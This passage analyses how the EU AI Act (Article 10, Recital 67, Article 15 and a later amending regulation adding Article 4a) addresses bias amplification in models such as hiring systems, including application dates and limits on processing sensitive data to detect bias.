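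As worded, Article 10 covers some causes of amplification but doesn't require anyone to measure it. A careful examination of the data could find a link between gender and an unlabelled feature of a job application, but exaggeration caused by a threshold, a penalty on weights or the length of training isn't in the data. A developer could therefore correct the biases in a dataset and still produce a model that amplifies whatever bias remains.

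Two other passages come closer to addressing bias amplification. Recital 67 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that biases in data can gradually increase and "amplify existing discrimination". However, it refers to discrimination in society rather than a difference between a model's output and its training data, and recitals only explain the law. Article 15 (European Commission website), which is binding, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. This rule doesn't cover a hiring model that stays fixed after training.

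The duties in Articles 10 and 15 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety rules. The duties generally apply to systems on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly.

The same regulation added Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and affects how developers can measure amplification. It allows them to process sensitive data, such as people's race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Gender isn't in this category of data. The permission also covers systems that are not high-risk, though the article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in them. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.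 They can't share the sensitive data with other parties, which could make independent checks difficult. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias, so they may be unable to use it to check whether the bias returns.
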